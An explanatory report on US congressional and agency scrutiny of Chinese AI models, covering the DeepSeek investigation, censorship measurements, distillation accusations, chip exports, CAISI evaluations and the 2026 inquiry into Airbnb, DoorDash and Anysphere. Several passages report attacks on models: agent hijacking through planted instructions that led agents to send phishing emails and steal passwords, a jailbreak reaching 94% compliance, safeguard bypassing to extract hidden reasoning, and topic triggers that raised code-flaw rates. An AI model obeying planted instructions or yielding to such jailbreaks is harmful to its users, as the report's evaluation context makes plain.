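# Congressional and political scrutiny of American engagement with Chinese AI institutions

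## Who examines American ties with Chinese AI institutions, and which ties

Since 2023, the United States Congress has investigated Chinese artificial intelligence companies, the American firms that use their models and the American universities that work with Chinese partners. Members have proposed laws to restrict or criminalise such ties, and politicians have attacked public discussion with Chinese scientists who study the risks of AI. Supporters of this scrutiny argue that Chinese companies and universities answer to a rival state, which American openness has helped. Critics fear a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation, publicity or loss of funding. They worry most about technical exchanges between specialists on AI safety matters such as test methods, incident reports or dangerous capabilities. Whether scrutiny deters these exchanges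 depends partly on who investigates, what they can compel and which relationships they examine.

### The Select Committee and its powers

The main investigator is the Select Committee, a House of Representatives panel that examines strategic competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. The House created it on 10 January 2023. The 365-to-65 vote fulfilled a Republican campaign promise and had support from both parties, according to MSCI's *U.S. House Creates New Committee On Competition With China* (2023).

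The founding resolution, *H. Res. 11* (2023), allows the committee only to investigate and submit policy recommendations. The committee has no legislative jurisdiction, so it cannot amend a bill or send one to the House floor. Its recommendations go to the standing committees, the permanent panels that handle bills. Its members can still introduce bills in their own names, as any House member can, which makes this limit less restrictive.

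The committee also has no permanent place in the House's rules, which each new House adopts for its two-year term. Its present mandate rests on a "separate order". The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains in *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress* that such an order works like a rule but lasts only for that Congress or a set part of it. The House renewed the committee on 3 January 2025 through *H. Res. 5* (2025) and changed its remit. The 2023 text referred to the "status" of the Chinese Communist Party's economic, technological and security progress, while the 2025 text refers to countering threats and adds "ideological" ones to the list. This gives the committee a stronger basis for asking about censorship and political slant in Chinese models. The renewed mandate set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for reports, and the House elected in November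 2026 has to decide whether to keep the committee.

The Select Committee's first chair, the Republican Mike Gallagher, left Congress in 2024, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, succeeded him. Speaker Johnson's office confirmed Moolenaar as chair for the following Congress, along with twelve other Republican members (*The Select Committee will continue under the leadership of Chairman John Moolenaar*, 2025). Eleven Democrats sat on the committee in September 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois led the Democrats as ranking member until January 2026, when Ro Khanna of California took over (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

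Investigations commonly begin with a letter that asks for answers or documents by a certain date. The letter itself has no legal force. In one dated 13 August 2026, Khanna (2026) put four sets of questions to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the government's testing of Chinese models and asked for a reply by 1 September. Lutnick could ignore it at little legal risk. A letter from Moolenaar is riskier to ignore because, as chair, he can issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or hand over documents. The *Rules of the Select Committee* let the chair do this without a committee vote or the ranking member's consent. They also adopt the House's regulations on depositions, in which members or committee lawyers question a witness outside a hearing.

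The minority has a larger role in hearings. The chair normally announces them a week ahead, witnesses testify under oath, and the minority can call at least one witness. In *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), for example, the committee's Democrats describe a hearing on 16 April 2026 at which the committee questioned witnesses about how China acquires advanced AI despite American export controls.

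Under one procedural rule, witnesses from outside government should disclose, as far as practicable, any payment or grant that an agent of a "foreign adversary" has made in the past five years to any organisation that pays them more than $10,000 a year. China is a listed adversary, and the House Select Committee on the CCP counts any entity under a listed government's control or influence as an agent. A professor might therefore have to disclose a grant from a Chinese state university to another department on the professor's own campus.

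A formal committee report needs a majority vote at a meeting, and members who disagree can attach dissenting views. Congressional staff also write reports without such a vote. The leaders of both parties may endorse a staff report, but its findings are still the investigators' case, and the people and companies it discusses have usually had no chance to challenge the evidence.

Members of the House Select Committee on the CCP also differ in their views. In September 2026 all eleven Democrats on the committee urged President Trump to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi Jinping, and Khanna convened a virtual hearing in favour of a US–China agreement on shared AI risks, according to the committee's Democrats. While supporting talks with China, Khanna also wanted more scrutiny of Chinese products. A month earlier he had complained that the government was doing too little to test Chinese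 models for propaganda.

### The rest of Congress

Other committees hold the legislative power that the Select Committee lacks. In the House, the Science Committee oversees civilian research agencies, Foreign Affairs handles export controls, and Education and Workforce deals with universities. The Armed Services committees of both chambers write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law to which members often attach other measures. The committees' work overlaps. At a House hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, one member announced a bill to establish the government's AI testing centre in law and praised the centre's study of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

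Senators do not sit on the Select Committee and act through their own committees and letters. In July 2026, Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Lutnick that he was concerned about American companies "increasingly relying on Chinese AI models" (*Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026).

### Five kinds of tie

The cases involve five kinds of ties to China, which differ in who takes part and what crosses the border. Politicians often speak of these ties as if they were all alike.

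1. Official talks take place between governments. The current channel is the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, agreed in September 2026, which China calls the China–US AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The State Department has ordered its staff to use it in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*.

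2. Technical contact between safety bodies is narrower and less visible. Britain and the United States offer a picture of it: in July 2026 their testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The equivalent with China would be to share such a finding, or the test behind it, with a Chinese institute and to receive the same in return.

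3. University research covers co-authored papers, exchanges of staff and students, and joint institutes, which are teaching or research establishments that an American and a Chinese university run together, usually in China.

4. Commercial use means that American companies build products on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many AI systems, the Chinese share of American usage has stayed above 30% since February 2026, against an average of 11% the year before, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so the figure probably overstates the share in American business as a whole.

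5. Unofficial expert dialogue brings together scholars, former officials and company scientists who speak for themselves. It ranges from closed meetings to public events such as the panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Chinese AI safety scientists in 2026.

The commercial tie has grown quickly because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. Several government agencies restrict certain Chinese AI platforms, but private companies may lawfully use them, as CDO Magazine notes. One attraction is price. SAN reports that the chief executive of Lindy, a start-up, expected to save millions by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. Another attraction is that the models refuse fewer requests. An August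 2026 letter on access to American models, from Senator Schiff's office (2026), describes a company that turned to a Chinese model to investigate a breach by an OpenAI model because American models' refusals hindered the forensic work.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. For example, a developer might put a million questions to a stronger system, record the answers and train its own model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over Chinese developers allegedly doing it with American models without permission. In written testimony for the April 2026 hearing, Yusuf Mahmood cited a letter on the subject from OpenAI to the Select Committee, along with publications from Google and Anthropic. All three companies compete with the developers they accuse, but they are also the ones with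 the usage records that could reveal unauthorized distillation.

Evidence about one kind of tie is of little use in judging the others. A firm that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers need not send anything to China, whereas a joint laboratory may pass on expertise every day. An exchange about dangerous capabilities might involve very little material, some of it highly sensitive. But the same institution can have several kinds of ties. Tsinghua University in Beijing is a research partner for foreign universities, a member of China's main AI safety network and the home of a governance institute active in international discussions. Suspicion about one of these roles easily spreads to the others.

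### The American bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is the obvious American party to any technical contact. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name, as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents in the disputes of 2025 and 2026 use the name CAISI.

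CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It deals with China as an examiner. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to assess "adversary" systems, including possible backdoors and foreign influence, and to represent American interests abroad, but does not list exchange with Chinese safety bodies among its duties. The Select Committee has encouraged CAISI's work as an examiner. In May 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Lutnick to have the institute do more to understand and predict China's progress in AI, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute To Counter China's Growing AI Threat*.

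The centre is poorly equipped to take on more work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director, Collin Burns, lost the post four days after starting in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

Its public output has shrunk too, although accounts differ on how far and when. On 26 June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He argued that CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek's security flaws helped American developers avoid unsafe Chinese systems (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July, after the letter. In August Khanna complained more narrowly that recent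 evaluations of Chinese models had left out propaganda and censorship. By November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The record fits a gradual narrowing better than a single halt in June.

Other agencies have taken over part of the testing. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and NIST has only a consulting role. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That month Trump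 put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

These changes complicate any claim that congressional scrutiny has a chilling effect. An official who works on classified tests can share little with a Chinese colleague, whatever Congress thinks. If American specialists keep away from Chinese safety bodies, the reason could be secrecy rules or a shortage of staff rather than fear of a subpoena.

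### The Chinese bodies and their links to the state

China has no close equivalent of CAISI. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence pivotal for the country's governance of advanced AI. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

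The network's leaders are well connected. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists among them Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The article describes the network's resources as limited.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in September 2024, was not on CnAISDA's first list of members, although its head, Zeng Yi, is one of the network's leaders. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes it and a similar body in Shanghai as local rivals for national status. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance focuses on policy and is a regular point of contact for foreigners.

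Almost none of these organisations is as independent of the state as an American private university. CAICT is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Shanghai laboratory has government backing. Members of Congress view these links to the state in light of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of making civilian research and industry serve military needs and vice versa. Under that policy, if a university group improves image recognition for traffic cameras, the armed forces could adapt its work for drones. An American who explains a test for dangerous capabilities to a CAICT engineer cannot know who will eventually use the test.

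The government's more formal tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled American goods and technology need a licence. A listing restricts what Americans send to an organisation, but does not by itself stop them from using what it publishes. It may also do little to hurt a company's prospects. According to the letter from Senator Schiff's office, the share price of one Chinese lab on the list roughly doubled after the US government suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026. The risk for safety researchers is that passing on controlled know-how in conversation can count as exporting technology. The controls generally do not cover published research.

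A ministry affiliation shows that an institute has a channel to the state, but not that anything harmful has passed through it. People who favour contact see that channel as a large part of an institute's appeal, because a Chinese institute without access to officials could do little with a warning about a dangerous model. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names CAICT as one of the most promising partners for foreign safety institutes and recommends evaluations as the topic to work on.

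## The Select Committee's 2025 investigation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2023, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, as OpenAI's o-series models do, and anyone could download its weights. The company's free chatbot reached the top of the American App Store. DeepSeek claimed that training cost only $5.6 million, and technology shares fell sharply (Claims Journal, 2025).

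President Trump called DeepSeek's progress "good" and a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Select Committee's leaders, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, wanted to know how DeepSeek had achieved it, and in January they jointly warned that smugglers were moving chips through Singapore. Experts who spoke to the House Science Committee that spring disagreed about what to conclude from DeepSeek's progress. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, said that a "Cold War" over AI would benefit nobody, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. Tim Fist argued for keeping export controls, which he described as the main obstacle to Chinese parity in AI. He quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips".

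On 16 April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi jointly released the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on DeepSeek, which has eleven pages plus endnotes. *DeepSeek Unmasked* draws on Chinese company filings, work by security firms, press articles and private statements from American AI companies, and calls DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security.

The committee began with ownership. Liang controls DeepSeek and also founded High-Flyer Quant, an investment firm that gave it $420 million and the use of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The evidence of a link to the state is weaker. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor, Liang studied under a professor whose research has military uses, and the company has ties to the state-backed Zhejiang Lab. Much of this would be true of many start-ups in Hangzhou. The committee has a stronger argument in Chinese law, which obliges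 companies, whoever owns them, to share data with the authorities and to keep AI output in line with "core socialist values".

### User data and China Mobile

The first of the report's four findings is that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. There is little dispute that the data goes to China. DeepSeek's own privacy policy states that it keeps user data there, and the committee lists chat histories, device details and typing patterns among the data the company collects. Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, attacks Washington's treatment of the company but accepts that using its app or paid service raises a real data sovereignty issue.

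The military company is China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications firm on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The Federal Communications Commission barred it from the American market in 2019. Researchers at Feroot Security found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The links are a reason for suspicion, but they do not establish what data, if any, the page sends to China Mobile. The House Select Committee on the CCP concedes that the extent of transmission "remains unconfirmed", but a paragraph later it writes that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks under Chinese government control.

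The investigators also cite researchers who found that DeepSeek's mobile app sent much of its data without encryption, which means anyone on the same network might intercept it. Claims Journal reported that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

All of this evidence concerns the app and the website. It does not apply to a company that runs R1 on its own servers, although the committee recommended that the federal government stop buying any Chinese models.

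### Censorship and the 85% figure

The second finding is that DeepSeek covertly alters its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, as Chinese law requires. The House Select Committee on the CCP supports this with Chinese regulations and side-by-side comparisons with ChatGPT and Claude. It also says that DeepSeek "alters or suppresses" its responses on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases, which became the best-known number in the report. The committee introduces the number with "It has been reported" and, in an endnote, cites a blog post from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models.

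The post, *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, is by Ian Webster, an engineer. He wrote questions on subjects that Chinese censors were likely to care about, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. He then used software to generate more, until he had about 20 prompts per subject and 1,360 in all. Some were requests for help with illegal acts, and one was for ways to get around media restrictions in Taipei to broadcast pro-independence messages.

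Webster sent the prompts to R1 through OpenRouter. He had noticed that the model skipped its usual reasoning when it gave a stock patriotic reply, so he counted every reply without reasoning as a refusal. This gave 1,156 refusals out of 1,360 prompts, or 85%.

Webster's rate is based on prompts he picked because he expected censorship. None asked for recipes, homework help or computer code. If someone asked DeepSeek 1,000 questions and ten touched on the subjects he tested, the model would refuse eight or nine at that rate, less than 1% of the total. Yet the committee's Republican majority announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated." The Democrats left the figure out of their release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

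The figure also does not measure covert distortion. Webster did not look for subtly slanted answers, which would pass unnoticed, unlike a speech about the One-China principle in reply to a practical question. He tested no American model either, so his result has no baseline. Models in general refuse more when the subject is a repressive government. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, models refused 34% of requests for material critical of such governments and 14% of requests for material critical of more permissive ones.

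Even the 85% figure may not be stable. Reporters at Ars Technica tried one of the prompts Webster had logged as refused and got a detailed answer, according to Kowatek's repost of their article, *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*. Webster thought the censorship was crude and found he could often evade it by setting a question in another country or asking for a work of fiction.

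However, other tests confirm that the censorship exists and suggest that it grew. In China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), researchers asked several DeepSeek models sensitive questions in Chinese. The December 2024 V3 model gave complete answers to 52% of them, and the first R1 to 30%. An updated R1, R1-0528, gave more stock replies than either.

The censorship also depends on how people access the model. Fortune (2025) found that a version outside DeepSeek's website would provide information about Xi Jinping, which the online R1 would not, but it balked when asked whether he had done anything bad. Part of the censorship is a filter on DeepSeek's own service, and part is in the model's weights, so that part remains when the model is run elsewhere.

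### The distillation accusation

The House Select Committee on the CCP based its third finding, that DeepSeek very probably trained R1 on the outputs of American models, mostly on OpenAI's claims. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not show users the full reasoning of its o-series models, which is valuable training material for a rival. It also said that DeepSeek staff had used its models to grade answers and filter training data, and that R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled those of its own models.

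Resemblance to ChatGPT is the weakest of these points, because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's text and any developer who trains on web pages will absorb some of it. Account records would be much stronger evidence. The committee describes DeepSeek staff using aliases, dozens of accounts and international banking channels to hide their identities, but it cites no source for this. OpenAI's statement is in a document "on file" that outsiders cannot check. Unnamed industry leaders told the investigators that they had "high confidence" in the accusation.

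The committee described the distillation itself as "highly likely". It also called the practice "unlawful" and "stealing", although the only rule it quotes is OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using the company's output to build competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but the report does not address the harder legal question of whether it is also theft.

The two press releases also differ in that the Democrats wrote that DeepSeek was "likely" trained on unlawfully obtained material, while the House Select Committee on the CCP's majority omitted the "likely". DeepSeek answered the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 along with the reviewers' questions. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model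 could include AI-generated text. American companies made more detailed accusations in 2026.

### Nvidia's chips

The committee worded its fourth finding most cautiously, saying that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted" from export to China. The numbers come from SemiAnalysis, an analytics firm, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to 30,000 H20 chips and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100.

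The word "currently" matters in that sentence because some of the restricted chips were once legal to sell to China. Nvidia designed the H800 and later the H20 to stay within the export limits of their day, and it could lawfully sell both there until Washington tightened the rules. The administration restricted the H20 in the same week that the report appeared. The A100 was legal to sell before the October 2022 controls. Possession of these 50,000 chips would therefore not show that anyone had broken the law. The 10,000 H100s would be much harder to explain, but their number is an outside firm's estimate.

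The House Select Committee on the CCP suspected smuggling through Singapore. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had risen steeply as China's share fell, yet chips physically shipped there brought in less than 2% of revenue. Because of this gap, the committee asked whether Chinese buyers were diverting chips sold through Singapore. Nvidia had a more ordinary explanation that also fits the revenue figures. Claims Journal quotes the company as saying that customers pay in Singapore for products that go to other places, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". Nvidia added that it followed the government's export rules "to the letter".

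Arrests in Singapore seemed to be better evidence. According to the committee, the authorities there had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The Reuters headline in the committee's endnote supports only a narrower claim, that Singapore had charged the three with fraud and that the media had linked the case to Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department was still investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained chips illegally.

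### The recommendations and the Nvidia inquiry

Most of the committee's recommendations concern chips. It asked for more money for export enforcement, controls on the H20, rewards for whistleblowers, and location checks built into chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. It also wanted limits on remote access to data centres that use American processors. Another proposal would bar the federal government from buying Chinese models or using them on its devices, which members of Congress were already pursuing in bills.

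A second group of proposals deals with "strategic surprise", the danger that China might make a decisive advance in AI before Washington noticed. The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted agencies to monitor Chinese progress towards highly advanced systems and suggested that they identify the companies, data centres and researchers most critical to it. It also called for safety and security tests of frontier models. It did not propose exchanges with Chinese specialists about the dangers of such systems, and a Chinese scientist could reasonably wonder whether meeting American officials would lead them to identify him as one of the critical researchers.

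On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia's chief executive. They asked about every customer from 11 Asian countries, particularly Malaysia and Singapore, that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and asked who ultimately used the chips. They set a deadline of 30 April. *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the inquiry and cited media reports that several DeepSeek researchers had past ties to the Chinese military.

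The committee got the H20 controls it wanted, but it cannot be credited with them, because Nvidia had disclosed the new restriction and a charge of up to $5.5 billion before the report came out. Three months later, in July, the administration let H20 sales resume. Moolenaar, the committee's chair, objected in a letter to Lutnick, writing that his April report had shown that H20 chips "directly enabled" R1 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). On H20s, the report contains only an estimate that DeepSeek owned some. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also sent a protest, linking the reversal to trade talks over rare earths and suggesting that the administration had misled Congress about its reasons.

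Nvidia handed over documents, and Moolenaar, the committee's chair, described them in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026, this time without a Democratic co-signer. He wrote that Nvidia engineers had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support" that helped it train models efficiently on H800 chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for business customers. Moolenaar cited two think-tank publications to link this help to the Chinese military. A Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief covered the reported use of DeepSeek models in military hospitals and mobilisation offices, and a Jamestown Foundation report described procurement records that pointed to wider military use.

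Moolenaar quotes Nvidia's records on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on the claim that the V3 model needed only 2.788 million hours of H800 time. Both phrases also appear in the technical report that DeepSeek published with V3 in December 2024. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that time would cost about $5.6 million, the figure that had startled investors. These quotations do not show that Nvidia's help was important, though the documents as a whole may well do so. Moolenaar also reports no findings about customers in Singapore and Malaysia, the original subject of the inquiry.

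He also restated the 2025 findings without the qualifiers "highly likely" and "appears", saying that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property" and "runs on" restricted chips. According to TaiwanPlus, Nvidia replied that China's military does not depend on American technology.

Moolenaar conceded that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist when Nvidia helped it, and that nothing in the public record had identified it as a military contractor. He took this as proof that military-civil fusion makes civilian and military customers impossible to tell apart. He wanted Lutnick to strictly enforce the certification rules for exporting the newer H200 chip, even if that ended sales to China. Nvidia faced a congressional inquiry into its help even though it had followed the rules in force at the time, which is a warning to anyone considering technical contact with a Chinese laboratory.

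Moolenaar's letter contained new evidence about the model's weights. The security firm CrowdStrike had downloaded R1 and asked it to write code. When a prompt mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, the chance of a severe security flaw in the code rose by up to 50%. CrowdStrike could not establish why. Whether or not anyone at DeepSeek intended the effect, the result weakens the argument that a Chinese model is harmless once it runs on an American computer.

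### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

While the committee gathered documents, officials at the State and Commerce Departments were testing Chinese models. By July 2025 they were asking the models standard questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers matched Beijing's official positions, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). That month Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese systems and publish the results.

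CAISI released its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. They ran DeepSeek's published weights on their own machines, as Liz Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so they needed neither permission nor help from the company.

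The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark of ability. The scores below show the percentage of tasks solved and are from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which reprints them alongside results for a later Chinese model.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
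| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

Lutnick summed this up by describing DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". That is fair for cybersecurity, but V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 in science and mathematics. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss on every test except the two for cybersecurity. Gpt-oss is the American model in the table that companies can download and run, as they can with DeepSeek's. CAISI found GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

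The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or other material that an AI agent reads while doing a job. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

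The 85% figure can be compared with CAISI's censorship tests, which checked whether answers to politically sensitive questions repeated misleading Party claims. Ticong reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI's measure is closer to what the Select Committee meant by manipulation than Webster's, which counted refusals on provocative prompts. The difference between languages also matters for policy, since most Americans use the models in English.

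Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the evaluation would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The testers, however, described their results as preliminary and their measurements as having "methodological limitations", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

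Hartford, who makes AI models with few restrictions, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in the weights, that outsiders could not repeat its private tests, and that it had not checked American models for American bias. He also accused it of failing to distinguish the app, which sends data to China, from the weights, which do not. Lutnick invited that complaint by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous" in his statement. But Hartford was wrong to say that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. Keeping tests private also prevents developers from training their models on the questions.

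CAISI's next study of the company is hard to reconcile with the charge of propaganda. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing CAISI's earlier headline finding on cost. It put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a gap of about two months, and an American executive had told the Select Committee in 2025 that the lead was "closer to three months".

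The V4 study also indicates how far testers can get without the developer. CAISI's staff checked their setup of the model by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. They could do this only because DeepSeek releases both its weights and its results, and could not have done it with a model that existed only on a Chinese company's servers. Outside tests also cannot establish why R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, or what DeepSeek had tried in order to prevent it. Chinese engineers were working on the same weakness. Ticong notes that Huawei and Zhejiang University built a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. An American specialist who wanted to compare methods with these engineers would have had to deal with Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019.

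## The 2026 investigation of American companies that use Chinese models

In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, the Select Committee was mostly concerned with the company's website and app, which it called a "direct channel" for foreign intelligence gathering, as CyberScoop reported. By 2026, many American companies were running Chinese open-weight models inside their own products, and the committee turned its attention to those companies.

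In October 2025 Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee announced a joint investigation six months later, they gave his remark as a main reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China's economy and security, was also studying Chinese models other than DeepSeek. Its March 2026 paper *Two Loops* describes how cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and logistics networks, which then produce data that improves the models.

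### How the committees worked

On 29 April 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. They asked about the companies' use of Chinese models, their reasons for choosing them and any communications with the developers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Garbarino's committee can advance legislation, unlike Moolenaar's Select Committee.

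The chairmen added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation in a letter on 31 July. In the letter, which appears in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that companies may pick Chinese models for their "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization".

All three companies handed over documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and security executives, and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. The chairmen list these sources in the foreword to their report and mention no Chinese developer among them.

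The report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came out on 20 November 2026 with a classified annex. President Trump had returned hours earlier from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

### Who uses the models, and why

The committees' first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and in ways that are hard to track. The second is that companies use them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. The case studies support both findings.

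Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so their financial accounts would not show that they use Chinese AI.

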